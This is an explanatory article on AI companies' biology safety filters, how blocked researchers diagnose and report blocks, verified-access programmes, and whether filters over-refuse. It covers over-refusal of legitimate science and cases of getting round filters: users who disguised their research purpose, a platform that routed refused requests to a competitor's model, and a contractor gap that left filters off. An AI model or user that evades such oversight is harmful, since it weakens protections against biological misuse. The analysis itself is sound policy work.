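OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives out API credits that expire after a year, and it reviews applications every three months. Safety researchers must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. The programme's page has advice for those who have received a warning or lost access, so OpenAI evidently expects some safety research to trigger enforcement.

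Anthropic's AI for Science Program similarly offers free credits to academic and nonprofit scientists working on topics Anthropic considers a priority. Anthropic states that the programme gives no access to non-public models and no exemption from its Usage Policy. Anthropic can take action against a participating organisation whose prompts break the rules too often. A grant could let a safety team run more tests and so trigger more blocks.

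Researchers can get looser filters through Anthropic's verification programmes, which cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. In its September system card, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 relaxes safeguards in those two fields, without mentioning AI development. A safety team might qualify as a security organisation if it tests hacking abilities, or as a life sciences organisation if it tests biological risks. A researcher who studies deception or training methods has no obvious category.

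| Arrangement | Who it is for | What it gives | Looser filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers who apply for a grant | Credits | No |
| Anthropic's AI for Science Program | Academic and nonprofit scientists | Credits | No |
| Anthropic's verification programmes | Verified security and life sciences users | Access to stronger models | Yes, in their own field |
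| Private testing agreements | Evaluators the developer works with | Can include models without safeguards | Yes |

Developers can make exceptions when they want to, as the last row shows. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let the institute see its safety monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections during testing so that testers could examine parts of the system separately. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training.

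These arrangements let evaluators separate a model's abilities from the effects of its filters. But the developer decides whom to work with, and UK AISI is a government body with its own security staff and resources. A university group can't simply apply for the same terms. It is also less free to publish an unwelcome finding if its access depends on the developer's goodwill.

An open exemption would be harder to design for AI safety than for security. A penetration tester can show that a client has authorised a test. Safety researchers often work inside companies that compete with Anthropic, and the methods they develop can make models more capable as well as safer. A university group that only evaluates existing models is an easier case, because it doesn't need help building a new one. Anthropic could check who the group is and what it has published, much as it does for security teams.

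For now, researchers can't apply to have their accounts treated as trusted, and the closest thing to individual treatment is automatic. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, partly by considering "a range of account trust signals". It doesn't say what these signals are or whether a record of safety research counts.

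## What a blocked life scientist can do, from diagnosis to verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give vetted biologists looser filters, an option most AI safety researchers lack. Applying takes time, though, and is the wrong remedy when the filter has made a mistake. Before deciding what to do, a blocked scientist needs to find out what stopped the request and whether the developer meant to stop it.

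Suppose a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students at a US university are developing a vaccine against a mosquito-borne virus. In one week, Fable 5.2 passes three of their requests to a weaker model. The professor wanted slides for a first-year lecture on how vaccines work. The postdoc wanted to redesign one of the virus's surface proteins so that it keeps the shape antibodies recognise. One of the students wanted to plan an experiment that grows the virus and tests whether antibodies from vaccinated mice stop it.

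### Finding out what stopped the request

In Claude's apps, the quickest way to tell whether a filter blocked a request is to check which model is named on the answer. When a filter fires, the app shows a notice and labels the response with the model that wrote it. The same happens when Anthropic reroutes a request from Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 to a less capable model, so people who never use Fable can see the notice too. If the model the user chose declines in ordinary prose, the refusal probably came from the model itself.

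People who reach Claude through their own software have to check the stop reason and the policy-area field, which is "bio" for the biology filter. According to the documentation for UK AISI's Inspect tool, that field can be empty when a filter block fits no named category, so an empty field doesn't prove that the model itself refused. Inspect also records the stop reason as "content_filter", so a student who searches its logs for the stop reason "refusal" could wrongly conclude that nothing was blocked.

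A block can be harder to notice in automated work. According to Anthropic, in Managed Agents, a service that runs Claude agents on Anthropic's computers, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. An analysis left running overnight could look finished or frozen the next morning.

| What the researcher sees | What probably stopped the request |
|---|---|
| A notice that Claude switched models | Anthropic's filter |
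| "refusal" with the label "bio" | Anthropic's biology filter |
| "refusal" with no label | The model itself, or a filter block outside the named categories |
| A polite explanation in prose from the chosen model | The model itself |
| An answer that breaks off partway | An output filter, a length limit or a lost connection; the stop reason should tell them apart |
| ChatGPT's sentence about "limited access to this content for safety reasons" | OpenAI's filter |

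Once the group knows that a filter blocked the requests, it can compare each one with the published rules. Anthropic has allowed biology teaching on Fable since August, so the block on the professor's lecture looks like a false positive. The postdoc's request combines virology with molecular design, and the student's is plainly virology. Anthropic restricts both fields, so those two blocks are intended.

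The scientist has to repeat the comparison for each company. OpenAI's 2025 rules for ChatGPT agent restricted work on biological agents that can replicate. They might have allowed the postdoc's request, since a surface protein can't replicate by itself, but they would still have restricted the student's experiment, which involves growing the virus.

The filter checks everything the model reads, which according to Anthropic includes content from connected services and Claude's memory, so something other than the wording of the request may have set it off. If the professor had attached the lab's virus protocols to the conversation about the lecture, those may have triggered the block. The group should note what the model had read, because a block on the protocols would be intended even though the lecture is harmless.

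### Recording which model answered

After a fallback, part of the group's data comes from a different model. This can do more damage than a random loss of quality, because the filter reacts to the subject of the request.

Suppose the group asks Fable 5.2 to extract data from 200 papers, half on how the virus replicates and half on the human immune response. Fable gets 95% of the entries right, and Opus 5 gets 85%. If the filter sends 60 of the virus papers to Opus 5 and none of the immunology papers, accuracy will be 89% on the first half and 95% on the second. The group might conclude that papers on viruses are harder to interpret, when the whole difference comes from the switch. (The accuracy figures are invented.)

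Users can prevent this in the apps by turning off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation instead of going to another model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a consultancy for life science companies, calls this the safer setting for research teams. However, somebody has to be there to restart the work.

IntuitionLabs recommends that software calling Claude directly save the exact model identifier and the time of every call, along with any fallback entries in the response. It also recommends recording final refusals separately from answers that a fallback model wrote. With those records, the group could drop the 60 papers that Opus 5 read, or have Opus 5 read all 200 so that the comparison is fair.

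Even without a fallback, the same request can produce different results. IntuitionLabs cites a preprint on 480 data analyses run with six models. Some of the estimates led to different conclusions even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make output as predictable as possible. Recent Claude models no longer let users change the temperature. The group therefore can't expect to reproduce an answer exactly, but it can repeat an important analysis several times and report how much the results vary. It should do this before Anthropic retires the model, because nobody outside the company will be able to run it after that.

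### Reporting the block

Claude's apps have a "Send feedback" option for wrongful blocks. Anthropic asks people to use it when a block seems unrelated to the subjects its filters cover, or when their legitimate work keeps getting blocked. It says these reports help it narrow the filters. The professor's lecture is worth reporting because the rules already allow it and Anthropic can fix the problem by improving the classifier.

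A useful report would include the request, the time, the model, any policy-area label, and a list of what else the model had read. The group should consider what the conversation contains before sending the report. Anthropic doesn't train its models on data from Team and Enterprise plans by default, but it may use conversations that customers submit as feedback to improve its models or products, according to its *Claude Team plan for scientists*. The professor risks little by submitting the conversation about the lecture. The postdoc's conversation may contain unpublished sequences, and any collaborators who own them should have a say in whether to submit it.

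In *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI gives similar advice to people who have trouble with GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life scientists. It asks for the exact error message, the approximate time and, for software that calls the model directly, the request ID. It also asks customers not to put sensitive research data in an ordinary support message.

Reporting the other two blocks will probably achieve less. The filter did what Anthropic designed it to do, so the postdoc and the student would be asking Anthropic to change its rules. Anthropic invites reports about legitimate work in restricted fields, and many reports together might influence what it allows next, but neither researcher can rely on that when planning a project.

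Disguising the purpose of a request is a bad idea even for someone with good intentions. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic blocked several accounts whose users had bypassed its regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their research. A vaccine group that did the same would look similar in the logs and could lose its accounts.

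### Working with the models that remain

Much of the group's work doesn't need the strongest model. Opus 5, the fallback, can surely write slides about vaccines, so the professor may be able to use its answer unchanged.

For harder work, choosing a model may be better than accepting the automatic fallback, which is usually Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. That is about twice Opus 5's score. Opus 5.5 also has filters and may hand over the request too, so switching to it won't always help. Switching is permitted, though, and Anthropic tells developers that they can usually get an answer by sending a declined request to another Claude model.

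Developers who arrange the retry themselves can avoid paying full price for the same text twice. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the response includes a token that lets them retry at the lower rate for already stored text.

Some of OpenAI's scientific tools are also open to people without special access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a Life Sciences Research plugin that connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 databases and biology tools. Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace, has guided workflows for checking and analysing sequencing data and doesn't require access to GPT-Rosalind. These tools could save the students a lot of time on routine analysis, but they don't change the filters, so the student with the live-virus experiment would still be blocked.

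### Free seats and credits

Both companies offer scientists free or cheap access, which is easy to confuse with verified access because it also involves an application and a check on the applicant.

Anthropic's Team plan for scientists is for principal investigators (heads of research groups) at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes. For-profit companies and contract research organisations can't join. Anthropic usually confirms the professor's position within seven business days, and the professor can then invite the postdoc and the students. Standard seats are free for 12 months, and premium seats with higher limits cost $15 a month each, so the group would pay either nothing or $60 a month.

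This check confirms only that the professor runs a research group, not that the group can be trusted with dangerous biology, and passing it doesn't loosen the filters. When Anthropic expanded the plan, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would "still be limited to our Opus-class models" for now.

The AI for Science grants, worth up to $50,000 in credits per project, come closer to a safety review. Anthropic screens each proposal to make sure the research couldn't enable harm. But the programme doesn't give access to non-public models, so the vaccine group could pass the screening and then spend its credits on a model that blocks its work.

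OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is open to research faculty and postdocs in supported countries who have published in their field within the past three years. Eligible fields include biology and chemistry. Students can't apply but can join by invitation, according to the University of Oklahoma's staff guide, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The programme is separate from GPT-Rosalind, and membership does not include access to that specialised model.

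### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

The postdoc and the student need a route that does change the filters. Anthropic has offered one in some form since it introduced its ASL-3 filters in 2025, when it let some users work with models whose output the classifiers didn't restrict. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information (Anthropic).

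A formal programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, followed in 2026. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it announced the expanded free seats. When it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. A few days later, IntuitionLabs still described the programme as an invitation-only test. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic was telling life scientists they could apply, so older articles that call it invitation-only are out of date.

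The programme gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers for the same policy areas as Fable 5, according to Anthropic documentation that IntuitionLabs quotes. Verified scientists can therefore still be blocked, and they should keep recording refusals.

Access to Opus may matter as much to the postdoc as access to Mythos. On Anthropic's test of designing new protein binders, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards. The older Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. On this kind of task, removing the filter from a good model may help more than moving to the best one. The programme only loosens the filters, so an approved group might do somewhat worse than 82.6% suggests.

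Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A round of protein design that used 5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens would cost $60, and 50 rounds would cost $3,000. A small laboratory could probably afford that, but it is a real expense compared with a free seat.

Monitoring could be a bigger obstacle. By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Mythos models for 30 days. Some cybersecurity customers already have agreements that Anthropic won't keep their data, and they can stay on those agreements with Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's system for storing the data on the customer's side is available. Anthropic's product page doesn't extend this exception to life scientists. If the vaccine group works with patient samples under a contract that forbids outside data storage, it has to resolve the conflict before using the model.

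Anthropic describes the recipients of Mythos 5.2 as "vetted organizations", so the professor would probably need to apply on behalf of the laboratory or the university. The 2025 criteria suggest preparing proof of affiliation, a clear account of the research, approval from the university's biosafety committee, and a description of who can use the account and how the group protects its data, though Anthropic may ask for other evidence. An organisation that isn't ready to apply can leave its details on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* page and hear from the company if it may be eligible.

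A group outside the United States should ask about its eligibility before doing any of this, for two reasons. The US government is a partner in the programme, and when Anthropic brought Mythos 5 back after the export controls of June 2026, it restored access for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. Neither fact shows that the current programme excludes foreign laboratories.

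### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has several routes, and which one suits the vaccine group depends largely on what contract its university already has.

OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks material associated with weapons or other acute risks, applies its usual policies and monitors closely for abuse. Institutions request an application from their account representative, so the group can't apply if its university has no agreement with OpenAI.

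Organisations can apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research through a public form, even if they have never had an OpenAI account. The programme covers OpenAI's ordinary models, not its specialised ones. Applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

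Its broad list of acceptable work includes vaccines, diagnostics, public health, biosafety and supervised teaching. But an approval covers only the activities in the application, so the group should describe both the protein design and the live-virus experiment. If it later takes up a different virus, it should tell OpenAI, because the terms require customers to report material changes.

The other conditions suit a university better than a group of four. The form includes questions about channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who oversees access and watches for insider threats. The customer must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims caused by use of the access that breaches the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to do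 so.

Whoever signs also declares that they have the authority and all the internal approvals needed to do so. Most professors can't accept open-ended liability on their university's behalf, so the application will probably have to go through the legal office. At a public university, that office would also have to work out whether the exception for government bodies applies. This may take longer than OpenAI's review.

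The terms set no fixed date for renewal. OpenAI can attach new conditions, or suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary. The group should keep a plan for finishing its project with ordinary models.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI reserves its most capable biology models for GPT-Rosalind customers. It launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the US, and since 11 September it has accepted eligible organisations worldwide. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved users in a secure system.

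There are two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Each tier has its own safeguards, and OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. The Research models are more capable, but Research customers have been through an additional review.

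Planning the student's experiment sounds like a Discovery task, but growing a virus is the kind of work OpenAI treats as high-risk. The application should describe the experiment plainly so that OpenAI can decide which tier the experiment needs. Approval for Discovery doesn't carry over to Research.

The Rosalind Academic Plan is the most promising route for this group. It offers free seats to laboratories at US universities, and unlike other free seats, these give access to a restricted model. The professor or another designated lead applies, and then controls who in the laboratory can use the model. If the university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the laboratory has to apply through that agreement instead. Approval of one laboratory doesn't cover others at the same university.

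The plan doesn't let customers call the model from their own software, so the postdoc couldn't build it into an automated design pipeline. It also doesn't automatically include the data protections of an Enterprise agreement, which could again be a problem for work with patient samples.

Groups that need the model in their own software may have another option if their work is defensive. The Rosalind Biodefense Program supports projects on disease surveillance, preparedness and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. OpenAI welcomes academic applicants and people who have already built an application that could use GPT-Rosalind. A vaccine project against a dangerous virus seems to fit, but the group would have to show how the project improves public health or preparedness, not only that it is good science.

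It's unclear how much a specialised model would help. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills, and no better on the other five. In a separate test on unpublished RNA sequences, its best-of-ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, but a working scientist usually can't tell in advance which of ten answers is best. OpenAI has since released newer versions of both GPT-Rosalind and its general models. Before applying, the group could test a current general model on the part of its work that the ordinary filters allow, and see where the model falls short.

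If an approved scientist still can't find the model, the cause may be that access hasn't been activated, rather than a filter. After OpenAI approves the application, an owner or administrator at the organisation has to accept the terms and activate access. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research also stays off for the first two weeks unless an administrator turns it on.

The routes compare as follows:

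| Programme | Who may apply | What it opens | Limits and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists at organisations that Anthropic vets | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology filters | Filters still run; Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default |
| OpenAI's Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | Weapons work and other acute risks stay blocked; close monitoring |
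| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations, with or without an existing account | Ordinary models for approved biology | Only the activities in the application; customers report misuse within 24 hours |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday research | Its own safeguards; stricter monitoring than Research |
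| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same, after an additional review | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Its own safeguards; internal use only |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Heads of laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind through complimentary seats | No access from the laboratory's own software |

Approval from one company has no effect on another's filters. A group that works mainly with Gemini would have to ask Google what it can offer.

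### Who is left out

All of these programmes work through organisations. In cybersecurity, an individual with government ID can apply for looser filters at both companies, but an independent biologist has no comparable route.

The difference exists because much of what the companies want to check belongs to an institution: a biosafety committee, a channel for reporting misconduct, somebody who can withdraw a colleague's access. A person working alone can prove who they are but can't supply this oversight. The requirement makes most sense for work with live pathogens, which hardly anyone can do legitimately outside an institution. It makes less sense for a computational biologist who analyses published sequences at home and has no laboratory that needs oversight.

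In the vaccine group, the student with the live-virus experiment can use GPT-Rosalind only if the professor applies and adds them. A student whose supervisor isn't interested, or who is between laboratories, has no way to apply. Independent researchers can't borrow a login from a friend at an approved institution, because OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to internal work by authorised personnel and forbids sharing credentials.

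Access also depends on where a laboratory is. A university laboratory in Nigeria that works on Lassa virus can't use the Rosalind Academic Plan. It can apply for GPT-Rosalind through an Enterprise or Business agreement, but it would pay the published prices, while a similar laboratory in the US might get free seats. The Nigerian group may have the stronger claim to help with a Lassa vaccine, since the disease occurs in Nigeria.

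Verified access can also fail to help people who use AI through another company's product. GPT-Rosalind isn't available on Amazon's Bedrock service, and approved customers can't build it into products for outside users. If the vaccine group uses commercial laboratory software that runs on OpenAI's models, the group's own approval won't change how that software behaves. Anthropic is a little more flexible about where its models run, since IntuitionLabs reports that Mythos 5.1 is available on Amazon's cloud with limited access.

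Both companies have widened access during 2026. OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind from the US to the rest of the world within five months, and Anthropic went from inviting participants to taking applications within about three months. Anthropic has also said it plans to consider further ways of opening its models to dual-use biology research. But on its sign-up page, Anthropic promises to contact people whose organisation may be eligible, so independent biologists have little reason to expect that the next expansion will include them.

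## How to judge whether a filter is set too strictly

Most blocked scientists will keep working under the ordinary filter, because they can't get verified access or don't think it is worth the paperwork. Whether that filter is too strict can't be judged by counting the harmless requests it blocks. Even if 98 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless, the filter can be worth having if those 98 blocks do little harm and the other two prevent something terrible.

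### When blocking pays

Suppose a request is harmful with probability *p*. Answering it adds harm H if it is harmful, and blocking it costs C if it isn't. On average, answering costs *p* × H and blocking costs (1 − *p*) × C, so blocking is cheaper when:

*p* > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a block costs a researcher $100 in lost time, and answering a harmful request adds $100 million of expected damage. The filter should then block any request whose probability of being harmful is above 100 ÷ 100,000,100, or about one in a million. If one in a thousand people who ask for help with a toxin wants to hurt somebody, a filter following this rule would block all thousand, because answering would cause about $100,000 in expected damage per request and blocking would cost about $100.

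These figures are illustrative, but $100 million isn't outlandish. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Covid-19 cut economic output by $13.8 trillion. An answer that raised the chance of a pandemic on that scale by 1 in 138,000 would add $100 million of expected damage. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so reasonable people can disagree about H by a factor of a hundred or more. The threshold changes almost in proportion.

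| Cost of a wrongful block (C) | Harm added by a harmful answer (H) | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| $100 | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 | $100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| $1 | $1 million | 1 in 1 million |

In the second row, H counts only the harm that the model adds, which is small when an attacker can get nearly the same help elsewhere. If 99% of the expected damage would happen anyway, H falls to $1 million and the developer should tolerate a hundred times more risk per request. Anthropic also argues that the model should be compared with the easiest alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

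A good fallback model lowers C. If Opus 5 answers the antivenom chemist almost as well as Fable 5, the block may cost $1 instead of $100, which justifies a stricter filter. But an attacker gets the fallback too, so blocking prevents only the extra harm the stronger model would have enabled. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. If the two models were almost equally useful to everyone, C and H would shrink together and the threshold might hardly move, as in the last row.

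C can also be much larger than an hour's pay. If one in 10,000 blocked requests would have brought forward a treatment worth $10 million, the average cost of a block increases by $1,000. With H at $100 million, the threshold then rises to about 1 in 91,000.

The same arithmetic applies to narrowing a filter. If each wrongly blocked request costs $100, letting through 100,000 more harmless requests saves $10 million. With H at $100 million, the change is worthwhile only if the developer expects it to let through fewer than 0.1 extra harmful requests. A drop in false positives, such as the 85% that Anthropic reported in August, is therefore not enough to establish that a change was wise.

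A developer also can't set the classifier's threshold to one in a million, because its score isn't *p*. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples might give a request a score of 0.5 even though hardly anyone who sends such requests in practice means harm.

### How much harm an answer adds

The best direct evidence on H comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In a trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans scored 25% on average in the internet-only group and 63% in the group that used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. But every plan had critical failures, and a higher score doesn't mean more deaths if the plan would fail anyway, so the result doesn't translate into a value for H.

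The effect looks smaller in the laboratory. Anthropic's August risk report cites a study in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, and 2025 models gave a 1.42-fold uplift (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, 2026). The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI may not have helped at all. Trained biologists are probably more worrying than novices because they are closer to being able to make a weapon, but there seem to be no published laboratory trials of how much AI helps them.

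Comparing AI with the internet may also overstate H now. If an attacker can download an unfiltered model that is nearly as good, Claude adds only its lead over that model. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' models as a reason not to filter, and nobody would filter anything. Anthropic's February report therefore considers both the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

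H also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would make even a mediocre filter a serious obstacle. If a project needs 20 restricted answers and the filter misses half of such requests at random, all 20 get through about once in a million attempts. Real misses cluster, so the protection is weaker, but a developer who accepts Anthropic's assumption has less need for a wide safety margin on each request. Mowshowitz objects that an attacker may be stuck on a single step, so one answer could provide most of the help they need. If that is common, H is high for some individual answers and the case for a wide margin is stronger.

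Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. For catastrophes caused by new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's August report treats 1 in 50 per decade as the high end and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz thinks even the high figure is too low. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom thought that AI already adds meaningfully to the danger of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey supports a value of H above zero but is little help in estimating its size.

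### The argument over wide margins

Anthropic justified blocking almost all biology on Fable 5 by saying that misuse in this field could be catastrophic. It also wrote in its February report that biological attacks are hard to defend against and may come without early warning. A developer therefore can't count on seeing small incidents first and tightening the filter afterwards.

With a large enough H, this argument can justify blocking almost anything, so anyone making it needs evidence about the particular content in the margin. Answering a question about natural selection in giraffes adds no harm even when a terrorist asks it, so H is close to zero however bad a pandemic would be. Blocking the question makes sense only as a temporary side effect of releasing a model before a more precise classifier is ready.

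In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual-use and that anyone who wants special restrictions has to show that the technology in question is unusually dangerous. The biologist says Anthropic hasn't shown this publicly, because outsiders can't see the questions or answers in its tests for dangerous biology. The biologist did examine BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic shares with applicants, and reports basic errors, such as a question about a "human organ" whose data came from mice.

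Mistakes in a benchmark for ordinary bioinformatics are weak evidence about separate tests for weapons risk. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, although publishing those tests could spread dangerous material. (The blog's sponsor, Mechanize, builds training tasks for AI developers, and the post relies heavily on essays by its founders.)

The biologist and Anthropic disagree more deeply about timing. The biologist expects technology to advance gradually, which would let companies and governments respond to problems as they appear. Anthropic responds directly to this when it worries about missing warning signs. Gradual progress in AI helps only if the first serious misuse is small enough to learn from, and a pandemic might be too large for that.

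Critics also say that filters stop routine science while missing disguised hazards, and tests by Wintermute and colleagues give this claim some support. Blocking prevents harm only if the blocked requests are more dangerous than the ones that get through. If they aren't, making the filter stricter hinders scientists more without improving safety.

However, a filter can be useful without catching every disguised request. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined all of this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, far less than a stronger model would have given.

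### Has research moved elsewhere?

Researchers who can't get an answer from Claude or ChatGPT can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test of this, using a question about a way to remove human DNA from patient samples so that microbes are easier to identify. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, including DeepSeek V4 Pro for five cents. The molecular biologist who wrote the question scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

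This was one question with one grader, so it can't rank the models. But it shows that a block can prevent almost no misuse without hindering legitimate research very much, because the scientist had good alternatives and so would anyone with worse intentions.

When researchers switch to another model, the original developer can no longer see what they are doing. Open-weight models are easier to manipulate and can lack oversight, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A strict filter may therefore move some dangerous work to models whose logs nobody reviews.

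The September threat report contains stronger evidence that blocks can redirect work. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. They knew their academic customers disliked being blocked. But some of this work was what the filter was supposed to stop, so the case doesn't show how much legitimate research has moved.

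The evidence of delay is anecdotal. Individual scientists describe losing time and switching models, like the Lassa researcher who turned to DeepSeek. Nobody seems to have counted delayed or abandoned projects, so any estimate of C for science as a whole is a guess.

Biological data involves a similar trade-off. Restricting public data could slow science, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra, of the research organisation RAND, suggests tiered access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets that are easiest to misuse. Verified access applies the same idea to models, but it works only if someone can tell which users are legitimate.

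### Working scientists and uncertain intent

The threat report's five biology cases show how hard it is to judge whether a filter is too strict. Anthropic withheld names and countries, and found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in any of the cases.

| What the researchers were working on | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|
| A grant application to make chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests |
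| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to weaker models |
| A grant application on how poxviruses disable immune defences | Allowed it, and Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| A collection of venom peptides for designing painkillers and other drugs | Mostly allowed it |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and that it doesn't claim they intended harm. The company was more concerned because the chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute. But Anthropic's Klein said the company didn't know whether the research was meant for weapons, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

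Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. We can't estimate *p* from this number, because Anthropic chose which institutions to examine and doesn't say how many of the efforts were dangerous.

A check limited to whether an applicant is a real scientist would probably have passed everyone in the five cases. Confirming that the applicant is honest isn't enough either, because the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The check therefore has to cover the institution and the project as well as the person, which will sometimes count against an honest scientist with a worrying employer.

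The venom project is especially close to the antivenom chemist's work. It had an explicit medical aim, but some of its molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. Anthropic says the filter allowed most of the venom and toxin work by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Fable's broader rules would restrict both this work and the chemist's. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer such abilities. Anthropic selected these cases and runs such a programme, so it isn't neutral, but the venom case supports its point.

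Monitoring can pick up signs that neither a credential nor a single request reveals. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in official progress reports. In the chikungunya case, the blocked grant application led Anthropic to investigate, so a block can be a useful alert even when the user goes elsewhere. But monitoring catches misuse only after the user has received at least some help, and bans don't always last, as when the operator of the platform for virologists returned within days.

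### Fifty thousand people without filters

Anthropic also accidentally exempted contractors from its blocking filters for biological weapons. It pays these contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. The filters didn't run on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the August risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

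The vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic says many of them couldn't have stopped even attackers with basic technical training. The setting that turned off blocking also kept the traffic out of every review system. The deliberate exemptions in the February report included up to 10,000 for one life sciences company and a few hundred for other users, with a separate service for people who hold US security clearances. The accident probably gave unfiltered access to several times as many people as Anthropic had approved outside that service.

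After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

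Finding no clear cases of misuse in 133 million exchanges with 50,000 contractors is mildly reassuring about how rarely people try to misuse a model. But many of the exchanges came from the same people, so they aren't independent trials. Counted by person, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 17,000, even if the review missed nothing. The contractors were also doing paid tasks, and it's unclear how many knew that the filters were off. An attacker who did know might have behaved very differently.

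If a determined attacker could have exploited the gap by getting a job with a vendor, as Anthropic thinks was probably possible, then blocking more harmless questions from the public did little to stop that person. Closing the gap would have reduced the risk without blocking any more questions from biologists.

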